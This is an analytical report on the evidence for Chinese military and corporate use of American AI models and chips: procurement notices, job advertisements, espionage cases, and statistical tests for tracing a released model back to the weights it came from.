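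CSET has promised a study of what Chinese military procurement notices show. McFaul and Bresnick called it forthcoming in their April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, but it had apparently not appeared by early December. The article previews some of the evidence.

### Requests that name a model

In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a practice network for rehearsing attacks and defence. The range had to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August 2025, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, question answering, flight-path analysis and image comparison. McFaul and Bresnick also describe requests to use DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda.

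Reuters and Jamestown had reported on DeepSeek tenders six months before that article. Jamestown found dozens of procurement documents that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters reported, in a story the Taipei Times carried, that it had seen a dozen such tenders from 2025 and only one that mentioned Qwen. It could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. Jamestown had given Reuters its study before publication, so the two reports are not fully independent. Reuters's dozen is the more reliable count, and it is enough to establish that several PLA bodies wanted DeepSeek.

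The newest evidence is a joint investigation of Chinese AI models, published on 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the procurement records in it. The earliest, from October 2024, was for GLM models from the Chinese developer Zhipu on a military office network. In January 2026, the military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The Anhui request uses the same phrases, so the two notices may belong to one project, and an analyst should check before counting them separately.

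According to ChinaTechNews.com's summary, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the committees also found interest in running four Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, on isolated internal networks. This helps explain the PLA's choices, because a network with no outside connection can't reach a closed American model, which normally runs on the computers of its provider or of a cloud company the provider works with. Anyone can copy an open-weight model onto an isolated network.

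For the same reason, the notices don't show that DeepSeek itself works for the PLA. A contractor can download the weights and build a product without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. Many RFPs also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, so DeepSeek, founded in 2023, would have been ineligible to bid on them directly for much of the period. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek has "willingly provided" support to China's military. That may be true, but confirming it would require evidence other than procurement notices.

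The notices also contain nothing about distillation. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is buying models "distilled from U.S. models", and the House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. Both claims depend on evidence about how the Chinese developers trained their models, such as provider logs.

### Purchases of restricted chips

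In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US rules bar from export to China. It wanted them for research with the models DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Two months later, a military buyer requested a server with Nvidia's H20, a slower chip that the company designed for the Chinese market. McFaul and Bresnick say these are among hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

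The name "DeepSeek-70B" almost certainly refers to a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside R1, its best-known reasoning model. DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, on answers from R1. If this is the model in the notice, the laboratory wanted American chips to run a model built from an American one, although the notice gave only a Chinese name. A notice that names a model may therefore not reveal where its weights came from.

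Some units tried to rent computing power instead. In July 2024, one asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick cite this as an attempt to access controlled hardware through an intermediary. A supplier could have met the requirement with the older, less powerful V100s, which weakens the example.

Nvidia has played down such evidence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. A company spokesman, John Rizzo, told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand products don't enable anything new. The notices partly contradict Huang, since they show that some PLA units want the chips. Rizzo's point about scale is harder to dismiss, because a request doesn't prove delivery, sixteen chips are not many, and McFaul and Bresnick concede that they cannot assess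 how much American hardware the PLA uses.

Reuters could not tell whether the Nvidia chips in military research had reached China before the export ban of September 2022. Arrival before the ban is more plausible for the A100, on sale since 2020, than for the H100, which was only just reaching customers at the time. Reuters found 35 patent applications that mentioned A100s and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips among those filed in the previous two years by the National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with close defence ties. The A100 figure may partly reflect machines that these institutions already owned.

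Some evidence also points to a move to Chinese hardware. Jamestown found that one of the biggest military contracts involving DeepSeek went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company whose equipment relies mainly on Huawei processors. Sunny Cheung, the Jamestown fellow who had examined several hundred tenders, told Reuters that the PLA was making more use of contractors that claim to use only domestic hardware. Reuters could not confirm this, and contractors have an incentive to exaggerate. A move to Chinese hardware is compatible with demand for Nvidia chips because the PLA has many separate buyers. A research laboratory may prefer Nvidia while a command post has orders to buy Chinese hardware.

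### How soon the notices appeared

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The Anhui unit published its request in March, 40 to 70 days later. The request for H100s followed in May, 101 to 131 days after the release. Because DeepSeek released the 70-billion-weight model on the same day as R1, the second interval is probably the time from a model's release to a military request for it.

The PLA's interest in DeepSeek may predate R1. A study by Probasco and colleagues, whose notices end in December 2024, mentions requests for DeepSeek's models. It doesn't date those requests, but if they come from the main collection, at least one unit wanted a DeepSeek model before R1 came out. In that case, the delay in March 2025 would have been short partly because some buyers were already looking for a language model and only had to name DeepSeek's.

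Outside analysts took much longer than the buyers. For each request, the table gives the publication date of the source used above, but someone else may have spotted the notice earlier.

| Request | Notice | Outside report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM on an office network | October 2024 | November 2026 | 25 months |
| Cyber range with DeepSeek | March 2025 | April 2026 | 13 months |
| Sixteen H100s for DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | May 2025 | April 2026 | 11 months |
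| DeepSeek for translation and flight-path analysis | August 2025 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Servers for DeepSeek and Qwen in a command system | January 2026 | November 2026 | 10 months |

Jamestown was faster, publishing within about six months of the documents it used. It still published nine months after R1's release, and Haver's June 2025 study for Recorded Future had already judged it likely that the PLA had bought generative AI for intelligence work.

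These delays use up most of the warning a notice could give. If the Anhui unit chose a contractor within one or two months and allowed the usual three to six months for the work, the cyber range would have been ready between July and November 2025. CSET described the request in April 2026, when staff may have been training on the range for months. Analysts could shorten the delay by saving and searching new notices every day, which would also preserve any that later disappear from the web.

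### What a user of stolen weights would have to buy

A military unit would not issue a tender for stolen model weights, but it would still need computers to run them and might need a contractor to connect the model to its other systems. An outside analyst would have to judge whether those purchases looked unusual.

As with Meituan's model, memory sets the minimum number of chips: *N* weights of *b* bytes each need at least *N* × *b* / *M* chips with *M* bytes of memory. Companies rarely disclose the size of their closed models, so take a trillion weights as an illustration, and the H100's 80 gigabytes per chip:

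| Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | Minimum number of chips | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2 |
| ½ | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |

The rows with fewer bytes are for compressed copies, which may lose some accuracy. A unit serving many people at once would need more chips, but a small team could manage with one to four servers, which is a routine order size.

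The sixteen H100s requested in May 2025 have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, about six times the 204 gigabytes needed to hold the two models in the request at two bytes per weight. Retraining could explain the surplus. Retraining all of a model's weights commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer must also store the corrections to the weights and a running record of those corrections. A model with 70 billion weights would need 1,120 gigabytes, which is close to the amount requested. The same chips could also run a stolen model with a trillion weights at one byte each, but the surplus memory is probably not a sign of a hidden model.

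She learns little more from the brand of chip. A thief might prefer Nvidia chips to avoid rewriting the stolen model's software for Huawei chips, but most open-weight models also run most easily on Nvidia chips. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, as it was for ByteDance's job advertisement.

Integration work could reveal more, because a contractor has to know something about the model it is connecting. But the buyer can hide the model behind a standard interface, the set of commands other software uses to send it questions. The contractor could build and test the system with DeepSeek, and after delivery the unit could switch to another model that accepts the same commands without having to publish a new notice. The Anhui unit's phrase "DeepSeek and other large models" would cover such a change, though buyers usually choose such wording because they don't want to depend on one developer.

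A buyer could also avoid public notices by using computers it already owned or putting the servers on another project's budget. It could also mark the purchase as classified. In the 2020 records, about a quarter of entries were confidential or secret, so analysts could count them but learn little about them. Secrecy was most common at the stage where buyers state their needs, with 52 per cent of entries classified, compared with about one in eight contract awards. CSET's two later studies contain no classified documents.

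A military unit can also have contact with a developer without issuing a tender. The House committees reported that people associated with a Chinese military cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. If the channel exists, the unit could get help with a model without telling anyone else what it needs.

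A careless specification could suggest that a model was stolen. If a unit asked for Claude or a closed GPT model to run on an isolated network, with no sign of an arrangement with the developer, theft would be a leading explanation. It would also be one if the unit ordered software for a model whose internal dimensions matched no published design, although the model could instead be an unreleased Chinese one. CSET, Jamestown, Reuters and the House committees describe no requests of either kind. Every language model they name comes from a Chinese developer and either is available in an open-weight version or belongs to a Chinese company that could supply it directly.

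Requests for models built on DeepSeek are decent evidence that the units that published them don't have a better stolen model, since a unit that had one would have less reason to pay for a DeepSeek-based one. The requests are little evidence about an intelligence service that buys in secret, and none about a private company, which could run stolen weights on its own servers without ever having to issue a military tender.

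## What do job advertisements and researchers' careers show?

A private AI company doesn't have to publish tenders, but it does have to recruit. Its job advertisements describe work it hasn't yet found people to do, so they can give outsiders some idea of its plans before any product appears. Researchers' papers and profiles show who took the jobs and where they trained. Both kinds of record are better evidence of what a company can do than of what it has, which limits their use in determining whether it has someone else's model weights.

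### From careers page to dataset

To build a dataset, a program downloads every vacancy from each company's careers site and removes duplicates. Analysts then classify each advertisement by features such as city, type of work and experience required. Small decisions at this stage can change the results. When an advertisement listed several cities, Wu and colleagues divided it equally among them on their map, so a job open in Beijing and Shanghai counted as half a vacancy in each. When an employer gave a range of experience, such as three to five years, they recorded the lower figure.

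A single snapshot of job advertisements shows that a vacancy was open on the day of collection, but not how long it had been open, how many people the company wanted or whether it found them. An analyst has to repeat the collection and compare the results to see a company start or drop a line of work.

An earlier national study by CSET, published in November 2023, analysed Chinese AI job advertisements from the spring of 2021. It found more than three-quarters of the vacancies in three regions: the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Pearl River Delta in the south. Those vacancies predate ChatGPT, so they show little about language models, but they are a useful check on newer work. Wu and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the advertisements with a stated location listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, none of which is in the Pearl River Delta. The south's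 share is probably so small because they studied only six companies, which did not include Huawei or Tencent, both based in the southern city of Shenzhen.

### What six companies were hiring for

The six companies were DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, ByteDance, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). DeepSeek accounted for only 47 of the 1,604 advertisements, so conclusions about it rest on far less evidence than conclusions about all six.

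ByteDance's search for a CUDA engineer showed that it still used Nvidia chips, but another of its teams preferred applicants who knew Chinese chips, either Huawei's Ascend or Cambricon's. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips. GLM-Image has 16 billion weights, and Wu and colleagues think the largest Chinese models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger. Their best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the first and most expensive stage of training. The advertisements can't refine this estimate much, because a company would look for the same engineer whether it had a hundred Ascend chips or a hundred thousand.

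The evidence on data centres is firmer. MiniMax sought people to help build its own, DeepSeek advertised an operations job at one in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot was recruiting staff to rent cloud computing and to procure data centres. A company is unlikely to recruit data-centre staff in Inner Mongolia unless it has a site there or expects to have one soon. Young Chinese companies had therefore begun to build their own computing sites, as Alibaba and ByteDance did years ago.

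In the study, the Chinese companies required an average of 1.6 years of experience, while four American laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind) required 5.5. Part of this gap comes from how Wu and colleagues coded the advertisements. They counted every campus recruitment advertisement as requiring no experience. Their notes are inconsistent about other advertisements that gave no figure. In one note they say they counted these as zero too, and in another they say they left them out. Counting only the advertisements with an explicit figure raises the Chinese average to 3.4 years and leaves the American one at 5.5. The gap then shrinks from 3.9 years to 2.1, so nearly half of it depends on advertisements that gave no figure.

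Chinese recruitment customs explain much of the remaining difference. The government urges universities to place their graduates through campus recruitment, and ByteDance runs a programme called Top Seed for students and recent graduates. Nearly 20 per cent of the Chinese companies' open engineering jobs were campus vacancies.

### What the advertisements missed

Wu and colleagues also looked for, but did not find, signs that Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad, which would let them use advanced chips that American rules keep out of China. Five months later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot depended on overseas computing. The company expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost that access entirely. The House Select Committee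 on the CCP, one of the two committees behind the November 2026 investigation of Chinese models, has also described China as dependent on foreign cloud computing.

Moonshot may have started renting abroad after June, but a simpler explanation is that it didn't need to mention foreign servers in a job advertisement. The person who buys its cloud computing needs to know about prices and contracts, and Moonshot can wait until after the interview to say where the servers are.

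A company may also advertise no jobs in an area because it already has the staff it needs. Wu and colleagues recorded no vacancies for coding models or coding agents at MiniMax, although in October 2025 the company had released M2, a model designed largely for coding that anyone could download. An analyst who inferred from the lack of vacancies that MiniMax was not working on coding models would have been wrong.

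### Recruitment for distillation

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including recruitment notices, papers, patents, company disclosures and government records. Its story, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (17 November 2026), reported that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Researchers obtained answers and code from American models, companies built software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the material for training smaller Chinese models.

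The papers in the review show why this takes specialists. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. Somebody has to choose the questions, discard the bad answers and check the translations, and a company that does this on a large scale will hire people for it.

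A vacancy for such work is good evidence that a company distils models but poor evidence of whose models it distils. DeepSeek, for example, used its own R1 to train smaller models and would have wanted the same kind of staff for that. The papers are more useful here because they name the teacher model. They can also appear soon after that model's release. The Shanghai paper came within three months of OpenAI releasing the first version of o1 in September 2024, whereas the military papers on distillation took years.

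Recruitment can't show how much distillation matters, either. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. A company strong in all of these areas would advertise for people in each, whichever had contributed most.

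### Who works at DeepSeek

The researchers who build DeepSeek's models, which are among China's best, have more experience than the low requirements in job advertisements might suggest. Johnston and Zegart (2025) studied these researchers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, written for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. They traced the publications and employers of the 223 people named in the author lists of five DeepSeek papers from 2024 and 2025.

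Researchers state their institution on each paper, so analysts can trace a rough career by putting the papers in date order, such as a doctorate in Hangzhou, two years in California and then a job in Beijing. They can fill the gaps from CVs and professional profiles. The result is least reliable for people with common names, whose records databases may merge, and for engineers who seldom publish. A new employer does not show up until the researcher's next paper or profile update.

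Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had trained and worked only at Chinese institutions, according to a policy brief that Stanford's AI institute, HAI, published on the study. A core group of 31 averaged 1,554 citations each, which Johnston and Zegart offer as proof that DeepSeek's success did not come from inexperienced staff. A few famous members pull up that average, and the group's median was only 501. That is still higher than the median of 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's report on the safety of o1, so the conclusion holds.

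In the June 2026 update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart found that 70.3 per cent of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Eighty contributors had held a US affiliation at some point. They averaged 4,108 citations, more than any other group, and most of them now work in China. Citations are an unreliable measure of skill here, though. The median for all contributors rose from 249 to 681 between the two studies, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's 2025 papers.

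Johnston and Zegart write that these researchers carry "methods and credentials" from American institutions, which is a sensible description of what a move can transfer. A researcher who changes jobs remembers which experiments failed, how to mix training data and how to keep thousands of chips working together, and this knowledge can save a new employer months. But no one can memorise a model's weights, which may be a trillion numbers. Someone has to copy a file to transfer them, and an outsider can't tell from a CV whether that happened.

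A move is therefore weak evidence of theft. If an American affiliation were grounds for suspicion, there would be 80 suspects at DeepSeek alone, nearly all of whom probably only studied or worked abroad. Thieves also don't need anyone to move, because they can break in remotely or pay an employee who stays in their job. The career data make an innocent explanation of DeepSeek's models more plausible, because a company with so many accomplished researchers may well have trained good models without stealing any.

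### The front companies in Hainan

Job advertisements have helped to expose a secret operation at least once. In January 2020, Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group of researchers, argued that a cluster of technology companies on the southern Chinese island of Hainan were fronts for APT40, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state. CyberScoop reported that the researchers searched Hainan for suspicious companies, then looked for the people who worked there, and then for links between those people, the hackers and the government.

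The investigators began with advertisements from five companies, and the list grew to 13. Most of the vacancies were for staff any security company might want: penetration testers, who attack a computer system to find its weaknesses, and software or network engineers. But according to SC Media, one employer wanted experience of writing Windows Trojans, malicious programs disguised as harmless ones. Hainan Xiandun was looking for female English translators, preferably members of the Communist Party. The security writer Paganini reported that several of the companies advertised on university websites. Hainan Xiandun seemed to operate from the library of Hainan University, and its contact person was a professor of information security who had served in the PLA.

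In *Hainan Xiandun Technology Company is APT40*, Intrusion Truth rejected the innocent explanation that busy local people were running several businesses at once. No single advertisement could have justified rejecting it. The argument depended on the combination of hackers, linguists and shared contacts, and on technical evidence from the security industry that APT40 had used an internet address in Hainan.

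The US government supported Intrusion Truth's claim about Hainan Xiandun in July 2021, when it charged four Chinese nationals with hacking for the state and named the company as their front, as The Record's *US indicts four members of Chinese hacking group APT40* recounts. Ye reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the alleged hacking ran from 2011 to 2018. The evidence against the other 12 companies still comes mainly from Intrusion Truth itself. The *Financial Times* later identified 140 potential translators, most of them recent graduates, who had answered Hainan Xiandun's advertisements, according to Candid.Technology's *Chinese graduates lured to work digital espionage for APT40 hacker group*.

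The exposure came eight to nine years after the hacking began and one to two years after the last hacking described in the charges. The charges came 18 months after the exposure. How much of the delay was publication lag depends on when the companies first advertised. If they were advertising for translators in 2015, for example, anyone could have found the companies five years sooner.

A group that stole AI weights might recruit in much the same way. Its advertisements could show that it employed hackers and English speakers, but they wouldn't show which laboratory it had broken into or whether it had taken anything.

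### The Google engineer on stage in Beijing

Linwei Ding's case is closer to the theft of a model, though the files he took concerned the computing systems on which Google runs AI, not model weights. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and by early February 2026 a San Francisco jury had convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, as The Wire China (2026) reported from the trial.

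| Date | Event | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2022 | Ding starts uploading Google's confidential files | Google |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He meets investors in China for a start-up that presents him as its chief technology officer | The investors |
| By 30 May 2023 | He founds his own company, Zhisuan | Possibly readers of company records |
| November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan at an investor event in Beijing | Anyone in the audience |
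| 26 December 2023 | He resigns from Google | Google |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the presentation | Google |
| January 2024 | The FBI searches for his devices and other evidence | The FBI |
| March 2024 | Prosecutors charge him | The public |

The upload dates come from the second indictment, which the US Department of Justice summarised when it raised the charges from four counts to fourteen. The dates of his travels and his companies come from the department's announcement of his arrest, and the order of events in December comes from Fortune (2024).

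Ding made little effort to hide in Beijing, where he pitched a way to join thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. According to The Wire China, he claimed on a slide that fewer than ten people in the world had built or could build such a system on the largest scale, and that he was one of them. He was still a mid-level engineer at Google. Someone who compared the event's programme with a list of Google's staff could have found a serious conflict of interest that evening.

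That person could not have found the theft. Ding's public appearance gave Google a reason to investigate. Google then found the theft by searching the history of his activity on its network, according to Statfolio's *Former Google engineer indicted for stealing AI secrets to aid Chinese firms*. It also reviewed surveillance footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was away. An outsider who knew only about the public appearance would have had to guess whether Ding was a thief or an employee with an undeclared second job, which is far more common.

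The first public appearance described in the case came about 18 months after the copying began. Google heard of it one to two months later, and the public learned of the theft in March 2024, about 22 months after the first uploads. If company records named Ding as Zhisuan's founder in May 2023, there was evidence of his role six months before the appearance, but nobody seems to have connected it with Google.

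The delay may be even longer in other espionage cases. Ding had to appear in public because he needed investors. A government agency that ran stolen weights for its own analysts would have no reason to have the engineer responsible appear in public.

### Skills that might give away stolen weights

A team with a stolen model would do most of the same work as a team with a downloaded one. The table compares the skills each team might advertise for.

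| Advertised skill | Ordinary reason to want it | Use to a team with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Faster inference on Nvidia chips | Cheaper service for users | The same |
| Moving models to Huawei chips | Shortage of Nvidia chips | The same |
| Installing models on a customer's own machines | Customers who won't send data outside | The same, if the user wants secrecy |
| Collecting and scoring another model's answers | Distillation | None for running the model, some for training a student |
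| Rebuilding a model's software from its weights | Research, or conversion of poorly documented models | Essential if the thief did not get the software too |
| Experience with Google's own AI chips | Designing rival chips or large computing sites | Useful if the stolen model came from Google |

Installing models on customers' private machines is a normal business and need not be a sign of secrecy. Z.ai earned 73.7 per cent of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' infrastructure, and Wu and colleagues found that its job advertisements named state-owned enterprises and government institutions among its target clients.

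Rebuilding software is the best candidate in the table. The developer of an open-weight model normally publishes the design and working code along with the weights, and other programmers soon add support for it to the common inference programs. A thief who copied only the weights would have to work out how the pieces fit together from the names and sizes of the blocks of numbers. An advertisement for someone to reconstruct an undocumented model of several hundred billion weights would look odd, so a careful employer would ask for experience in "model conversion", which many companies need, and explain the rest to the person it hired. It might also give the job to its existing engineers.

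Experience with Google's chips is a weaker clue. Google runs its models on processors it designs itself, so someone who stole a model would have to adapt the software to Nvidia or Huawei hardware. As Ding's start-up shows, a company may also want people with this experience because it can profit from their knowledge of Google's computing systems without having any of Google's models.

Rare phrases also produce false alarms when an analyst searches many advertisements. If one ordinary advertisement in 500 happened to contain wording that would fit a stolen model, a collection of 1,604 would yield about 3.2 false alarms. If one of the six companies really was running stolen weights, and had a 5 per cent chance of posting one revealing advertisement, the expected number of true alarms would be 0.05. A given alarm would then have less than a 2 per cent chance of being genuine, which might justify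 a closer look at the company but not an accusation.

An analyst could instead look for a company that offers an excellent model but never advertises for staff to train one. That pattern would suggest that the company did not train the model itself. It would not show whether the company stole the model or downloaded an openly released one, since neither requires a pre-training team. A company that hired through referrals or before the first snapshot would look just as suspicious.

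## Can a released model be traced to the weights it came from?

Job advertisements can raise suspicions about a company, but once the company releases its model, outsiders can examine the model itself. Researchers have developed provenance tests, which are statistical tests of whether one model was derived from another's weights. The best tests make almost no mistakes on models of known ancestry. However, the tester needs information about both models, and normally only the developer of a closed frontier model has that information about it.

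### What the tester has to decide

A tester with a base model and a suspect model must decide whether the suspect's developer modified the base or trained the suspect independently from scratch. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem this way and counts both further training and compression as modifications.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn it into a hypothesis test. If θ_B and θ_S are the weights of the base and the suspect, the null hypothesis is that they are independent:

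H₀: θ_S ⊥ θ_B

The test gives a p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would match at least as closely as these two do. A tiny p-value is strong evidence against independence, but it doesn't show which model came first. The p-value would also be tiny if both models came from a third model.

Zhu and colleagues treat only a model's starting weights as random. Two models with separate random starting weights therefore count as independent even if they learned from the same data, or if one was distilled from the other by learning from its answers. A positive result is therefore evidence of copied weights, not of distillation.

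How much the tester can see of the suspect determines which tests are possible.

| Access to the suspect | Where it occurs | Test explained below | What the tester needs from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Models posted for download | Matching of hidden units | Its weights |
| Output probabilities | Some paid services for programmers | Training-order test | The order of its training data |
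| Text only | Chat pages and most other services | Stemma | Its scores for each possible next word |

The last column determines who can run the test. Anyone can download Llama and compare a suspect model with it. Unless someone has stolen them, only OpenAI has the weights of its closed GPT models, and only Anthropic has Claude's. Hu and colleagues note that the base model's owner usually does the testing.

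An outside analyst who downloads a suspicious model can therefore compare it with every open-weight model and perhaps find its source. If she finds no match, the developer may have trained it from scratch, possibly using another model's answers, or may have started from a stolen closed model. She can't tell which happened by comparing weights. The closed model's developer could, but may never announce the result.

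### Comparing the weights

A language model's layers contain thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. Because training starts from random weights, chance determines which unit ends up doing what. Unit 5 of one model has no more in common with unit 5 of an independently trained model than with its unit 5,000. But unit 5 of a fine-tuned copy still resembles unit 5 of the original.

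The main test by Zhu and colleagues measures this resemblance. For each layer, a computer compares every unit of the base with every unit of the suspect and pairs them off so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then calculates a rank correlation between each unit's number *i* and its partner's number π(*i*), where *h* is the number of units:

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(*i*) − *i*)² / [*h*(*h*² − 1)]

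If every unit has the same number as its partner, r is 1, but if the models are independent, the numbers match only by chance and r is close to 0. The distribution of r under independence is known, whatever data the two developers used, so the computer can convert r into a p-value for each layer and combine the layers into one result. A layer of a 7-billion-weight Llama model has 11,008 of these units, so even an r of 0.1 would occur by chance less than once in 10²⁵ attempts.

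Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which make 210 pairs. It gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. They also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the data. The test found no evidence that these two were related, with p-values between 0.64 and 0.82.

The test could also show which Llama the ChatBIT team used. By this test, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's first LLaMA and Llama 2 are independent of each other, with a p-value of 0.60. If the same is true of the 13-billion-parameter versions, anyone with ChatBIT's weights could determine in an afternoon whether it came from the first LLaMA, which leaked, or Llama 2, which Meta made generally available.

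This exact test requires both models to have the same design. Zhang and Goldstein's *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) avoids that restriction by comparing the rows of numbers that represent words in both models' vocabularies. The method correctly classified every pair in LeaFBench, a public collection of models with known ancestry. Moving the p-value threshold from 0.001 to 10⁻¹²⁵'¹⁰⁵ changed none of the results.

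Other methods give a similarity score instead of a p-value, and these scores can be misleading. REEF, a method published in 2025, compares the numbers inside two models as they process the same 200 texts, and treats a score of 0.5 or more as a sign of kinship. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that REEF flagged all 672 unrelated pairs in their trial. This was partly because of its formula, which gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976. But unrelated models still looked alike after Tang and colleagues corrected the formula, probably because training on similar text produces similar internal patterns. REEF does much better on LeaFBench, where Zhang and Goldstein report that it finds 63 per cent of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Its scores can therefore help rank pairs, but a score above its fixed threshold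 does not prove that two models are related.

Tang and colleagues' own method records how strongly each layer changes the numbers that pass through it. It separated all 98 related pairs from all 672 unrelated ones. A model's fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes and does not contain the weights, so a developer could give it and the private test questions to an auditor, who could then examine suspect models without holding the closed model. The auditor would still need access to the suspect model's internals.

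### Using the order of the training data

Language models remember what they read late in training better than what they read early. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test a suspect whose weights they cannot see. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing shows faintly beneath newer writing.)

Developers normally shuffle their training texts before they start. Suppose that the base model read text *x*ᵢ at time *t*ᵢ. The tester asks the suspect how probable it finds each text and calculates the rank correlation, ρ, between those probabilities and the reading times:

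φ = ρ( log μ(*x*ᵢ), *t*ᵢ )

Here μ(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the suspect assigns to the text. If the suspect descends from the base, it should assign slightly higher probability to the later texts, and φ should be above zero. An independently trained model has no connection with the base's shuffle, even if it was trained on exactly the same texts, so its φ differs from zero only by chance, and the test has an exact false-alarm rate.

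Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting the log-probabilities of another model that they know to be independent of the base. This cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With a correlation of 0.01, ten thousand texts would be too few to detect it, but a million would give a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of them. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged.

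The test also revealed an unexpected mistake. According to the documentation of one widely used Pythia model, its developers trained it on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test indicated that they had used the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

Only someone who knows the order of the training data can run this test, and even companies that publish their weights rarely publish that order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A closed developer that did so would let outsiders test suspect models without having to share its own model. This is probably the most practical way to confirm a theft independently, though it works only if outsiders can query the suspect model.

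A positive result would need careful interpretation, however, because the test rejects the suspect's independence from the base's training run, and a student model that learned from the base's answers is not fully independent of that run. Kuditipudi and colleagues detected the training order in text written by a model, so a student trained on such text might inherit a faint trace of that order. Their 40-odd derivatives were all modified copies rather than students, so they don't show how strong the trace would be.

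### Using text alone

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for unusual mistakes shared by models that return only text, as a teacher would with two pupils suspected of copying. Shared correct answers would not be evidence of copying.

They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, and keep 40 that the base answers wrongly. The base must give the same wrong answer when the options appear in a different order, and it must prefer that answer by a clear margin. An unrelated model must rarely make the same mistake. The tester then puts each question to the suspect four times, with the options in a different order each time, and calculates

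A = answers that match the base's / 160

The choice of questions affects how clearly the test separates a derived model from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the original on 32, and an unrelated Qwen model agreed on 21. On 40 selected questions, the fine-tuned version agreed on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, which is what guessing among four options would produce.

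Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs were wrongly flagged as related, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs, while the four older text-only methods detected between 7 and 19 per cent. Some of the older methods did badly because the base model received plain text and the suspect model received chat-style prompts. When both models received plain text, one older method ranked the pairs slightly better than Stemma overall, but Stemma still detected more related pairs at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

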